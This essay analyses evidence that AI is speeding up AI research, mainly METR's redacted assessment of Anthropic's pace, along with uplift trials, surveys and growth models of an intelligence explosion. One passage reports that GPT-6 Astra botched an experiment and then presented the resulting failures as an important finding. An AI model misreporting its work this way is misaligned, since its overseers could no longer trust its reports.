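RL used little computation at first compared with the rest of training, so companies could increase it very quickly. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, a post responding to the January revision, argues that growth in the horizon will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL makes up a large share of computing spending.

If reinforcement learning (RL) uses 1% of a company's training computation and grows tenfold a year while the total grows threefold, its share rises to about 3% after one year, 11% after two and 37% after three. Before the end of the fourth year, RL would need the whole budget, and after that it could grow only threefold a year. If every tenfold increase in RL brings the same gain in ability, the yearly gain from RL would then fall by about half. Progress could look like a straight line for several years before this slowdown, but that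 pace could not last because it depended on RL taking a growing share of the budget.

The timing of the speed-up fits this explanation. It began in 2024, when AI tools gave researchers much less help than they do now, so AI-assisted research is unlikely to have caused it. (METR's study of Anthropic reports a separate break in late 2025, on the company's internal AECI.)

Early evidence on how much RL contributed is less clear. ryan_greenblatt (2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*) had seen reasonable arguments that a large increase in RL might bring horizons of 8 hours by August 2025. RL did increase substantially, but GPT-5 reached only two to three and a half hours, depending on the version of METR's tasks. The post estimated that horizons doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically, with no very large jumps. If large increases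 in RL brought only moderate gains, slower growth in RL should slow progress less than the objection implies.

The predicted slowdown had not appeared in METR's data by November 2026, when the horizon was still growing about tenfold a year. The ECI is more ambiguous. Its record rose by 11 points between October 2025 and late April 2026, but by less than one point from then until the start of August. This could be the start of a slowdown or an ordinary gap between major releases, and the uncertainty in the scores is several times larger than that small rise. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the top two places.

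## An inside look at one company's pace

Benchmark charts of public models leave out the systems companies use internally, and they can show that the pace has changed without showing why. An evaluator inside a company can examine those internal systems and the reasons for a change. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and published its assessment on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a small project that used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, about fifteen interviews, and internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but readers cannot see most of the evidence.

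### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR's data included metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute in each domain, and forecasts for a future model, according to a list quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.) METR also had benchmark scores for unreleased models. It worked from records and interviews and did not ask to use those models itself, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

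METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of its conclusions matched his own.

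Full publication would still have left some questions open. METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free AI tokens for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. METR also notes that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. All this makes METR's overall judgement more like expert testimony than a result that others can reproduce, though none of it points to an error in the headline figure.

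### The benchmark estimate

The main public evidence of Anthropic's pace is AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An online explainer, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describes AECI as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, combined with Epoch AI's public data. Few results link the internal and public scores, so an AECI score can't be compared directly with a public ECI score.

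To test for acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores over time and compares their slopes. If the lines meet at date t₀, the score is

A₀ + b(t − t₀) before t₀, and A₀ + rb(t − t₀) after it,

where b is the earlier rate and r is the factor by which it rose. With the break in October 2025, METR's main estimate of r is 1.9, so the following year brought nearly two years of progress at the old pace. dprkay gives the recent trend on METR's chart as about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before the break.

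| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main AECI analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Different assumptions about difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR found most of them fit the data about equally well. Lewis's objection to the ECI applies here, since the choice of assumption can turn a near-tripling of pace into almost no change.

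Saturation makes the problem worse. On a benchmark that follows the S-shaped curve used for the ECI, a rise from 95% to 98% represents the same gain in ability as a rise from 50% to 72%. A few questions can therefore change a leading model's estimated ability substantially, and METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

METR offers two explanations for why the figure drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models already were, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If its models replaced more heavily tuned ones at the top of the chart, the best score would have risen less than ability did, and 1.4 would be too low.

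The overall judgement of "about twice" draws on the redacted evidence as well as AECI. Most, but not all, of the METR team agreed with it. It applies only to well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026) rightly stresses in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far it carries over to more complex work.

### A jump with the Mythos models

Much of the apparent acceleration could come from a single leap. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview about two months after releasing Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the rise in ECI score between the two models into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, from about 12 hours to 87. METR had estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024, and at that rate the same progress would have taken more than eight months. The leap was clearly large, although the 87 hours was converted from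 ECI scores rather than measured directly.

METR fits two lines that meet at the break, so a one-time jump shows up as a steeper slope. Suppose an index always rises by 15 points a year, except for a single jump of 7 points six months after the supposed break. If models are released at an even rate and the earlier line is fixed, the best line through the first year after the break has a slope of about 23 points a year. The pace appears to have risen by half, even though it was the same before and after the jump. With a second year of data and no further jump, the slope falls to about 20. If there was only a jump, the estimated acceleration should shrink as new models come out.

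Mowshowitz reports that newer internal models instead raised the estimate, from about 1.7 in a Haiku model's system card (the document Anthropic publishes on a model's abilities and risks) to 1.9. Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a step change and the pace was otherwise unchanged, but thinks the internal models rule this out. METR likewise judged that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-time jump. METR dated each unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees got access to it.

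Those extra models may provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. dprkay noticed that two of them share dates with public models and suspects that they are versions of the same underlying models. The scores in each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. Near-duplicates would make the trend look better supported without testing it much.

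The data also fit a mixture of the two readings. In one version, dprkay's line jumps at Mythos and is 1.63 times as steep afterward. The factor rises to 1.69 if the steeper slope starts ten weeks after Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview. The delay allows time for researchers to learn to use a new model and for their work to show up in the next one. dprkay guesses that Anthropic moved about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached double the old pace only recently.

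Anthropic's smaller Opus models have lately improved faster than its Mythos models, by about 35 points a year compared with 27 to 29. If both trends continued, Opus would soon overtake Mythos, so Opus progress should slow down or Mythos progress should speed up. dprkay suggests that Opus is catching up because Anthropic can now train it on Mythos's outputs, a technique called distillation. If so, anyone who measured Anthropic's pace from Opus alone would mistake some of this catching up for a lasting trend.

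For a forecast, the mixed reading is much closer to METR's than to a pure jump. If the pace stays 1.9 times as high, a given amount of further progress takes 47% less time than at the old rate, and if it stays 1.63 times as high, 39% less. A pure jump would save only a few months in total.

### Whether the scores outran the models

Scores can rise faster than ability if a company increasingly trains its models for the tests. Most of AECI's benchmarks are internal, so outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic did this. But the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, that Anthropic's break in late 2025 also appears in the ordinary ECI. The company's private tests therefore didn't create the break, though tuning to public tests could have contributed.

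METR suggests that Anthropic may tune its models less than other developers do, but this is only a partial answer because it compares companies, while the acceleration depends on how one company changed over time. If Anthropic had always tuned its models by the same amount, its scores would be too high but would still rise at about the right rate. Tuning could produce a false acceleration only if Anthropic had tuned its models more and more after October 2025.

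dprkay notes that people write new benchmarks in response to better models, and developers then train for those benchmarks. This could push scores toward a straight line regardless of how quickly the models' abilities are improving, so it could hide acceleration as easily as exaggerate it.

METR's strongest protection against this problem is the evidence it had besides benchmark scores, but Anthropic redacted much of that evidence. The public part isn't enough to rule out that tuning contributed.

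### Why METR ruled out training compute

A company's AI progress could accelerate without better ideas if its training computation began growing faster. METR had Anthropic's internal figures and is confident that this growth did not speed up enough to explain the acceleration.

The argument is about the growth of compute, not the amount. If C is training computation and A is the gain from better algorithms, then

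log(effective compute) = log C + log A.

Suppose C grew fourfold a year before the break in October 2025 and still does. It then adds the same amount to log(effective compute) every year. If capability scores rise steadily with that logarithm, growth in C contributes equally to both slopes, so the difference between them has to come from A, which in this simple picture includes better training methods and better data.

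Mythos Preview could look like a leap even if Anthropic kept increasing compute at the same rate. dprkay proposes that Mythos may have been on the compute trend while Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it.

Anthropic could also have changed how it divides its training compute while the total grew steadily. If reinforcement learning suddenly brings more improvement per unit of compute than pretraining, shifting compute to it raises A without changing the growth of C. METR saw how much compute Anthropic used for each kind of training, so it could examine this possibility, but outsiders can't follow its reasoning. Ruling out faster growth in training compute also doesn't show that AI is responsible, since more staff or a new training method would raise A too.

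### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, then without AI's contribution it would be about 1.2 times the old pace. METR calls its guess substantially uncertain, and according to Cotra, the reasons for it are among the redacted material.

The published interviews suggest a plausible way AI could have contributed to the speed-up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. But another said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. METR redacted one researcher's favoured interpretation, describing it only as a "non-AI factor". Staff estimate that AI makes their own work much more than twice as fast, but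 these estimates are of individual productivity, not the pace at which models improve.

AI was mostly helping people rather than replacing them, so an 80% share doesn't mean that AI does 80% of the research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large role when progress sped up in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI was causing most of the increase. That is slightly awkward to reconcile with scores that stay on one straight line, because the other factors would have had to fade about as fast as AI's help grew. This could happen, since a new training method may bring a burst of gains that then runs out. Or the pace may have risen in stages, as dprkay suspects, and the scores are too noisy to show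 it.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, challenges the 80% by looking at the compute that researchers use for experiments, as distinct from the compute that trains a finished model. Researchers who can test more ideas need more computation to test them on, so a company whose staff become more productive has a strong incentive to buy it. Tadepalli uses a model in which

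software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI triples effective labour and research compute stays the same, progress becomes 1.8 times as fast. If research compute also triples, progress becomes three times as fast, and labour accounts for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. If the same 55% applied to METR's 80%, AI's labour would account for about 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is under half.

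Whether this contradicts METR depends on what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought the extra research compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused that part of the speed-up too. The distinction still matters to forecasters, because to sustain the pace Anthropic would have to keep expanding its research compute as well as improving its AI.

### Whether Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI

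nostalgebraist proposes a cause that has little to do with AI doing research. When the industry's best ECI scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, with the arrival of reasoning models, nearly all of the change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's own trend showed no such break that year. In late 2025 it broke in the same way, with a sudden doubling of the slope and roughly straight lines before and after. On this account, Anthropic got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI did.

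nostalgebraist adds that if AI's leading edge had sped up once from reasoning models and again from AI-assisted research, it should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company doubled its pace once. Anthropic started with a slightly steeper trend, so after its own doubling it overtook OpenAI.

Several pieces of public evidence fit this account. OpenAI's models set four of the first five ECI records by reasoning models in Epoch AI's data, starting with o1-mini in September 2024, with one record by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in between. Epoch AI's slopes of 6 and 14 points a year differ by a factor of 2.3, not far from METR's 1.9 for Anthropic. The account would also explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 with all developers' models. If OpenAI had already sped up, the field as a whole was moving faster before October 2025 than Anthropic was, and there was less room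 for a further increase. (AECI's 29 points a year may look like a second doubling from Epoch AI's 14, but the two scales are not comparable.)

This account explains the date of the break less well. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the break, so having a reasoning model was evidently not enough to cause it. Anthropic might have expanded its reinforcement learning only later in the year, but outsiders can't confirm that from benchmark scores.

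METR published its assessment before nostalgebraist's post, so it does not respond to the post directly. METR says that non-AI factors probably mattered in late 2025, which is compatible with a delayed gain from reinforcement learning. Its statement about training compute does not rule out such a gain, because Anthropic could have moved existing compute to reinforcement learning. They disagree mainly about what sustains the pace now. METR attributes most of it to AI, based on evidence it could not publish. OpenAI's faster trend lasted well beyond 2024, when its AI tools were much weaker, so the year-long duration of Anthropic's faster trend is not by itself evidence that AI is responsible.

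OpenAI is the best available test of whether AI assistance can double a company's pace. If it can, OpenAI should speed up a second time as its researchers come to rely on comparable tools. nostalgebraist sees only one break in OpenAI's trend so far, which is evidence against a large general effect of AI assistance up to now, although one more year of model releases could easily change that. For now, METR's evidence that Anthropic sped up is considerably stronger than the public evidence that AI caused the speedup.

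### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic has its own reason to measure this, because its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments on managing the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, the version that took effect in July 2026 sets two conditions for meeting that threshold. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest rate they sustained before AI contributed much to AI research. Second, it must be plausible that the doubling comes from AI automating that research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

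The threshold addresses a possibility that Anthropic had overlooked earlier in the year, that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could do all of it. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that this omission left its conclusion about automated research inadequately supported. METR also thought that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

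Anthropic's next risk report, published in August, covered February to July. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". It still rated the risk from automated research as low, but ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found the company noticeably less confident in that rating because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

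The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in this version that one leading indicator pointed to progress 1.97 times as fast, and thought it more informative to describe the result as roughly two than as less than two. That criticism seems fair, because although the public wording was consistent with the central estimate, a reader would hardly have guessed that the estimate was very uncertain and within a few percent of the threshold.

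By November, Anthropic's public position had changed. In its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The same week, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold by then. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

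METR's figure of about twice the earlier pace uses a different baseline from the policy's. METR compared recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR warns that Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025. If Anthropic averaged 15 AECI points a year over that period but had earlier sustained 18, the threshold would be twice that, or 36 points a year, and the recent rate of 29 would be only 1.6 times the baseline. The scope also differs, because AECI covers well-specified tasks while the policy refers to overall capabilities.

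Other parts of the wording make the threshold easier to reach. Anthropic only has to expect a doubling, not observe one, and AI only has to be a plausible cause. Tadepalli's argument is relevant to the second condition, since research compute is one of the other inputs that the policy mentions. But if Anthropic bought more compute because AI was useful, it could still reasonably attribute the doubling to AI. The 95% interval for the pace is 1.5 to 2.8, so AECI alone isn't enough to tell whether Anthropic is above or below 2. The answer depends on the redacted evidence and on which past rate the company chooses as its baseline.

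## How much AI speeds up AI researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more than a factor of two, because their results also depend on computing power. Anthropic's staff do report that AI speeds up their work by a factor of about 12. But such self-reports can be badly wrong. In a 2025 experiment, programmers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

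### Randomised trials

METR ran an experiment with 16 experienced developers of open-source software, which anyone can read and help to write (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Each developer listed real tasks that their project needed, such as fixing a bug, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

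The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut that time by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Outside experts overestimated the time savings even more than the developers did, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning specialists a 38% cut.

The developers thought they took 20% less time with AI (1.25 times as fast), but they took 19% more (0.84 times as fast), so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5.

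The setting was hard for AI. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. AI often lacked the developers' unwritten knowledge of the code. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Becker and colleagues warn that AI might still help a lot with new projects or unfamiliar code. Much research code is new and short-lived, so the slowdown may not have applied to AI researchers.

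METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more). This means they worked about 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast, respectively. Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

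Some developers refused to take part, and 30–50% of those who did told METR that they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that could take 2 hours with AI but would take 20 without it. Suppose a developer has one such task and nine others that take two hours with or without AI. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, so AI nearly doubles the developer's speed. If the developer submits only the nine short tasks, the trial will show no effect.

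METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse. Some developers ran several AI agents at once or did other work while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR considers the results very weak evidence of how much AI's help had grown. Neither trial tested researchers at the leading AI companies, whose uplift matters most for forecasts.

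### What people report

Surveys are much cheaper than trials, but the answers depend on what respondents think "productivity" means. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked how much faster AI made their tasks, and it asked in three different ways how much more valuable AI made their work. The median answer was 3x for speed and ranged from 1.4x to 2x across the three measures of value.

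Both kinds of answer can be accurate. Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week coding and 20 on everything else, and AI makes coding five times as fast. The old coding now takes 4 hours, and the researcher spends the other 16 on charts and small tools that would have taken 80 hours by hand. The week's work would take 120 hours without AI instead of 40, so the researcher is working three times as fast. But if the extra charts and tools are worth as much as 10 hours of the old work, the researcher produces 1.25 times as much value.

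METR's respondents put the value of AI at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and expected 2.5x for March 2027. METR's trial measured a slowdown in the same period as the first figure, although with different people and tasks. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least 10x on two of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest answers of any group.

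Anthropic's self-reported figures have risen much faster. One of its system cards reported a median of 2x and a mean above 3x among heavy users, according to *wunan's shortform*, though wunan doubts that the true effect was so large. The card for Mythos Preview reported 4x. By November 2026, according to Cotra, staff were informally reporting about 12x from internal models.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what the 4x meant. It might mean that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast, which Redwood Research calls serial labour acceleration. It might mean that AI was as useful as having four times as many employees, which would help much less because people get in each other's way and some work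 can't be split. Or it might mean only that the previous week's work, which could include charts nobody needed, would have taken four times as long without AI.

Redwood Research guessed that the serial figure was about 1.55x, and that well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5x than to 4x. This doesn't refute the 4x figure, because Redwood had low confidence in its guess and Anthropic had not released the model. The criticism of the wording is stronger, since the same number could mean a modest change or a radical one.

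Survey design can also make AI look less capable. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the lowest answer was "<50% chance", which covers everything from impossible to nearly even. The form also referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". Five people initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic followed up only with them. Four then moved to the lowest option, and one never answered the question directly. METR recommends neutral wording, exact percentages and larger samples. For surveys of uplift, it suggests asking about value instead of speed, and asking managers or productivity researchers rather than individual staff.

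Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates the speedup from the amount of code produced instead of from self-reports. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If a researcher's output is the square root of the product of code and other work, eight times as much code makes the researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive, even if AI helps with nothing else. Kwa tries several such models and concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree.

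The conclusion assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines for tasks expected to take the same time. If Anthropic's code is padded by the same proportion, the 2.8 falls to 2.3, and if half of the remaining code has little value, it falls to 1.6.

### Tasks that AI finishes alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that agents in its research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. This figure doesn't measure what the agents achieved. In the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

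OpenAI's November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that in October agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23% in March. Performance varied widely by type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

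A simple calculation shows how these success rates might affect a researcher's time. Suppose a job takes a person three hours, and handing it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the person then does the whole job. At a 23% success rate, the average job takes 0.5 + 0.77 × 3 = 2.8 hours, hardly faster than doing it by hand. At 46% it takes 2.1 hours, an uplift of 1.4, and at 79% it takes 1.1 hours, an uplift of 2.7. Each additional percentage point of success saves the same amount of time, but from a smaller total, so uplift can accelerate while success rates rise steadily.

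The true uplift could be higher, because failed attempts may still be useful and researchers can do other things while agents work. It could be lower if checking takes longer or people miss mistakes. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so the rise from 23% to 46% understates the improvement if they gave agents harder work as the models improved, and overstates it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents are bad at.

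Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work show why checking AI output can take a lot of effort. Its staff graded models on tasks such as planning research and designing graphics, using the standards they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of their work if an employee had submitted it.

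In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low length limit for other models' answers that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about those models. Catching a mistake like that takes someone who knows the subject well, and fixing it means rerunning the experiment. The models doing the research did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

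In Epoch AI's November round, Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Epoch AI had already removed the task of making basic charts because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that models already do well lowers the average, so the scores understate how much of Epoch AI's work models can do.

### From faster people to faster progress

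Even if AI makes researchers much more productive, AI progress speeds up by less than their productivity does, because progress also depends on compute. Models improve with more training compute as well as with better algorithms, and researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

Suppose algorithms normally account for a share s of progress and training compute for the rest. If algorithms start improving a times as fast while compute grows as before, overall progress becomes

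P = s·a + (1 − s)

times as fast. Redwood Research takes s to be about two-thirds, so doubling progress requires algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast. With s = ½, they would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra likewise gets 2.5–3x, but uses a range of 2–3x because AI may not be responsible for the whole doubling.

The next step is from algorithms to labour. Cotra uses the same kind of formula as Tadepalli,

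a = L^α × C^(1−α),

where L is the increase in effective labour, C is the increase in experiment compute beyond its usual growth, and α is the importance of labour. If labour and compute matter equally, α is ½. With no extra compute, L then has to be the square of a, so algorithmic progress at 2–3x requires labour at 4–9x. Redwood Research sets α at 0.55, Tadepalli's figure, and finds that doubling overall progress takes a labour uplift of about 5.3x.

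That is enough to double progress at first, but not to keep it doubled, because the easy ideas run out sooner. For example, suppose a normal year's progress in algorithms makes further progress take 50% more research effort, which new staff and compute normally supply. After six months at 2.5 times the normal pace, algorithms are nine months ahead of schedule, and research takes 1.5^0.75, or 1.36, times as much effort as new staff and compute can supply. If AI has to make up the difference through labour alone, its uplift must rise by a factor of 1.36 squared, from 6.25x to about 11.5x, and reach 21x after a full year.

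Cotra estimates that Anthropic may now need an uplift of about 10x, though substantially more or less is plausible, and notes that this is close to the 12x that staff report. The agreement is weak support, since the 10x depends on rough assumptions and nobody has published the question staff were asked. If staff were thinking of speed, the ratio between speed and value in METR's survey would reduce 12x to about 6–8x. By Cotra's formula, with s at two-thirds, progress would then be 1.9 to 2.2 times as fast, before allowing for the ideas already used up.

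The table shows how much the answer depends on the link between labour and compute. It assumes that algorithms account for two-thirds of progress, that experiment compute grows as usual, and that easy ideas are not yet scarce.

| How labour and experiment compute combine | Progress with labour at 2x | Labour at 4x | Labour at 12x | Labour needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour matters more (α = 0.7) | 1.4x | 2.1x | 4.1x | 3.7x |
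| Redwood Research's main estimate (α = 0.55) | 1.3x | 1.8x | 2.9x | 5.3x |
| Both matter equally (α = 0.5) | 1.3x | 1.7x | 2.6x | 6.3x |
| Compute matters more (α = 0.3) | 1.2x | 1.3x | 1.7x | 21x |
| Work and experiments take turns, for equal time | 1.2x | 1.4x | 1.6x | Impossible |
| Compute is a strict bottleneck | 1x | 1x | 1x | Impossible |

Redwood Research considers α values of both 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, but doubling progress takes nearly six times as much labour at 0.3 as at 0.7. This difference may explain a disagreement with Anthropic, which said at the time of Mythos Preview that doubling progress would take an uplift of about 40x, roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research thought 40x was far too high, but the formula gives 39x if α is 0.3 and algorithms account for only half of progress. Anthropic hasn't published its model, so it may have had other reasons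 for its estimate.

In the last two rows of the table, no amount of labour can double the rate of progress. Suppose each research cycle takes one day of human work and one day of waiting for an experiment. If researchers work four times as fast, a cycle takes 1.25 days instead of 2, so research goes 1.6 times as fast. Even if the human work took no time, the cycle would still take a day, so research could go at most twice as fast. If researchers already have more ideas than they can test, working faster doesn't help unless they also get better at choosing which ones to test.

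Bottlenecks can limit a researcher's uplift in the same way. If AI speeds up a fraction q of the work by a factor k and the researcher still has to do the rest, the uplift is 1/((1 − q) + q/k). Someone who spends half their time coding can therefore at most double their output, even if AI makes coding instant. Kwa's approach can give an uplift of 2.8 for the same person because it assumes that extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Under the formula above, a 12x uplift is possible only if AI speeds up at least 92% of the job. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's results on tasks that need judgement, or with OpenAI's report that high-level planning made up only a minimal share of its agents' output.

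Compute probably limits AI research less than the strictest bottleneck assumption implies, because researchers can use extra labour to save compute. They can catch bugs before a long run, make code more efficient, or test an idea on a smaller model first. This works less well for ideas whose benefits appear only at full scale. We can't tell from OpenAI's records how far labour can replace compute, because the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI's available compute had also grown significantly.

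Companies can also buy more compute for experiments, as Tadepalli argues Anthropic has done. If that compute rises fourfold along with labour, overall progress becomes three times as fast in every row of the table.

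## Whether acceleration should be expected to continue

New ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so progress keeps accelerating only if research effort grows faster than this difficulty. The economist Charles Jones modeled this for whole economies in 1995, and forecasters now apply his model to AI. In the model, whether progress keeps accelerating depends mainly on one number, r, and published estimates of r fall both above and below the critical value of 1.

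### The growth model

Let A be the level of AI algorithms, for example how much useful work they get out of a unit of computation, and let R be research effort. Apart from a constant factor, algorithms improve at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · R^λ.

The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the effort makes progress only 1.6 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, R^λ/A^β, so growth slows as A rises unless R rises too.

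Suppose R grows at a steady rate n, because companies keep hiring people and buying chips. The growth rate of A then settles at the value g where the two effects cancel. That happens when βg = λn, which means

g = r · n, where r = λ/β.

With r = 1, research effort that doubles every year makes algorithms twice as good every year, which is steady exponential progress without acceleration. If the effort stops growing, progress slows. With λ and β both equal to 1, the next doubling of algorithm quality takes 1.4 years and the one after that 2.9.

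Now suppose AI does all the research on a constant number of chips. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). As A rises, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if r is below 1.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates both cases with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two copies. Each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before in one version of the example, and 1.5 times as many in the other. If no work is duplicated, r is about 0.63 in the first version and 1.7 in the second.

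| Doubling of efficiency | Papers needed (r ≈ 0.63) | Months taken | Papers needed (r ≈ 1.7) | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

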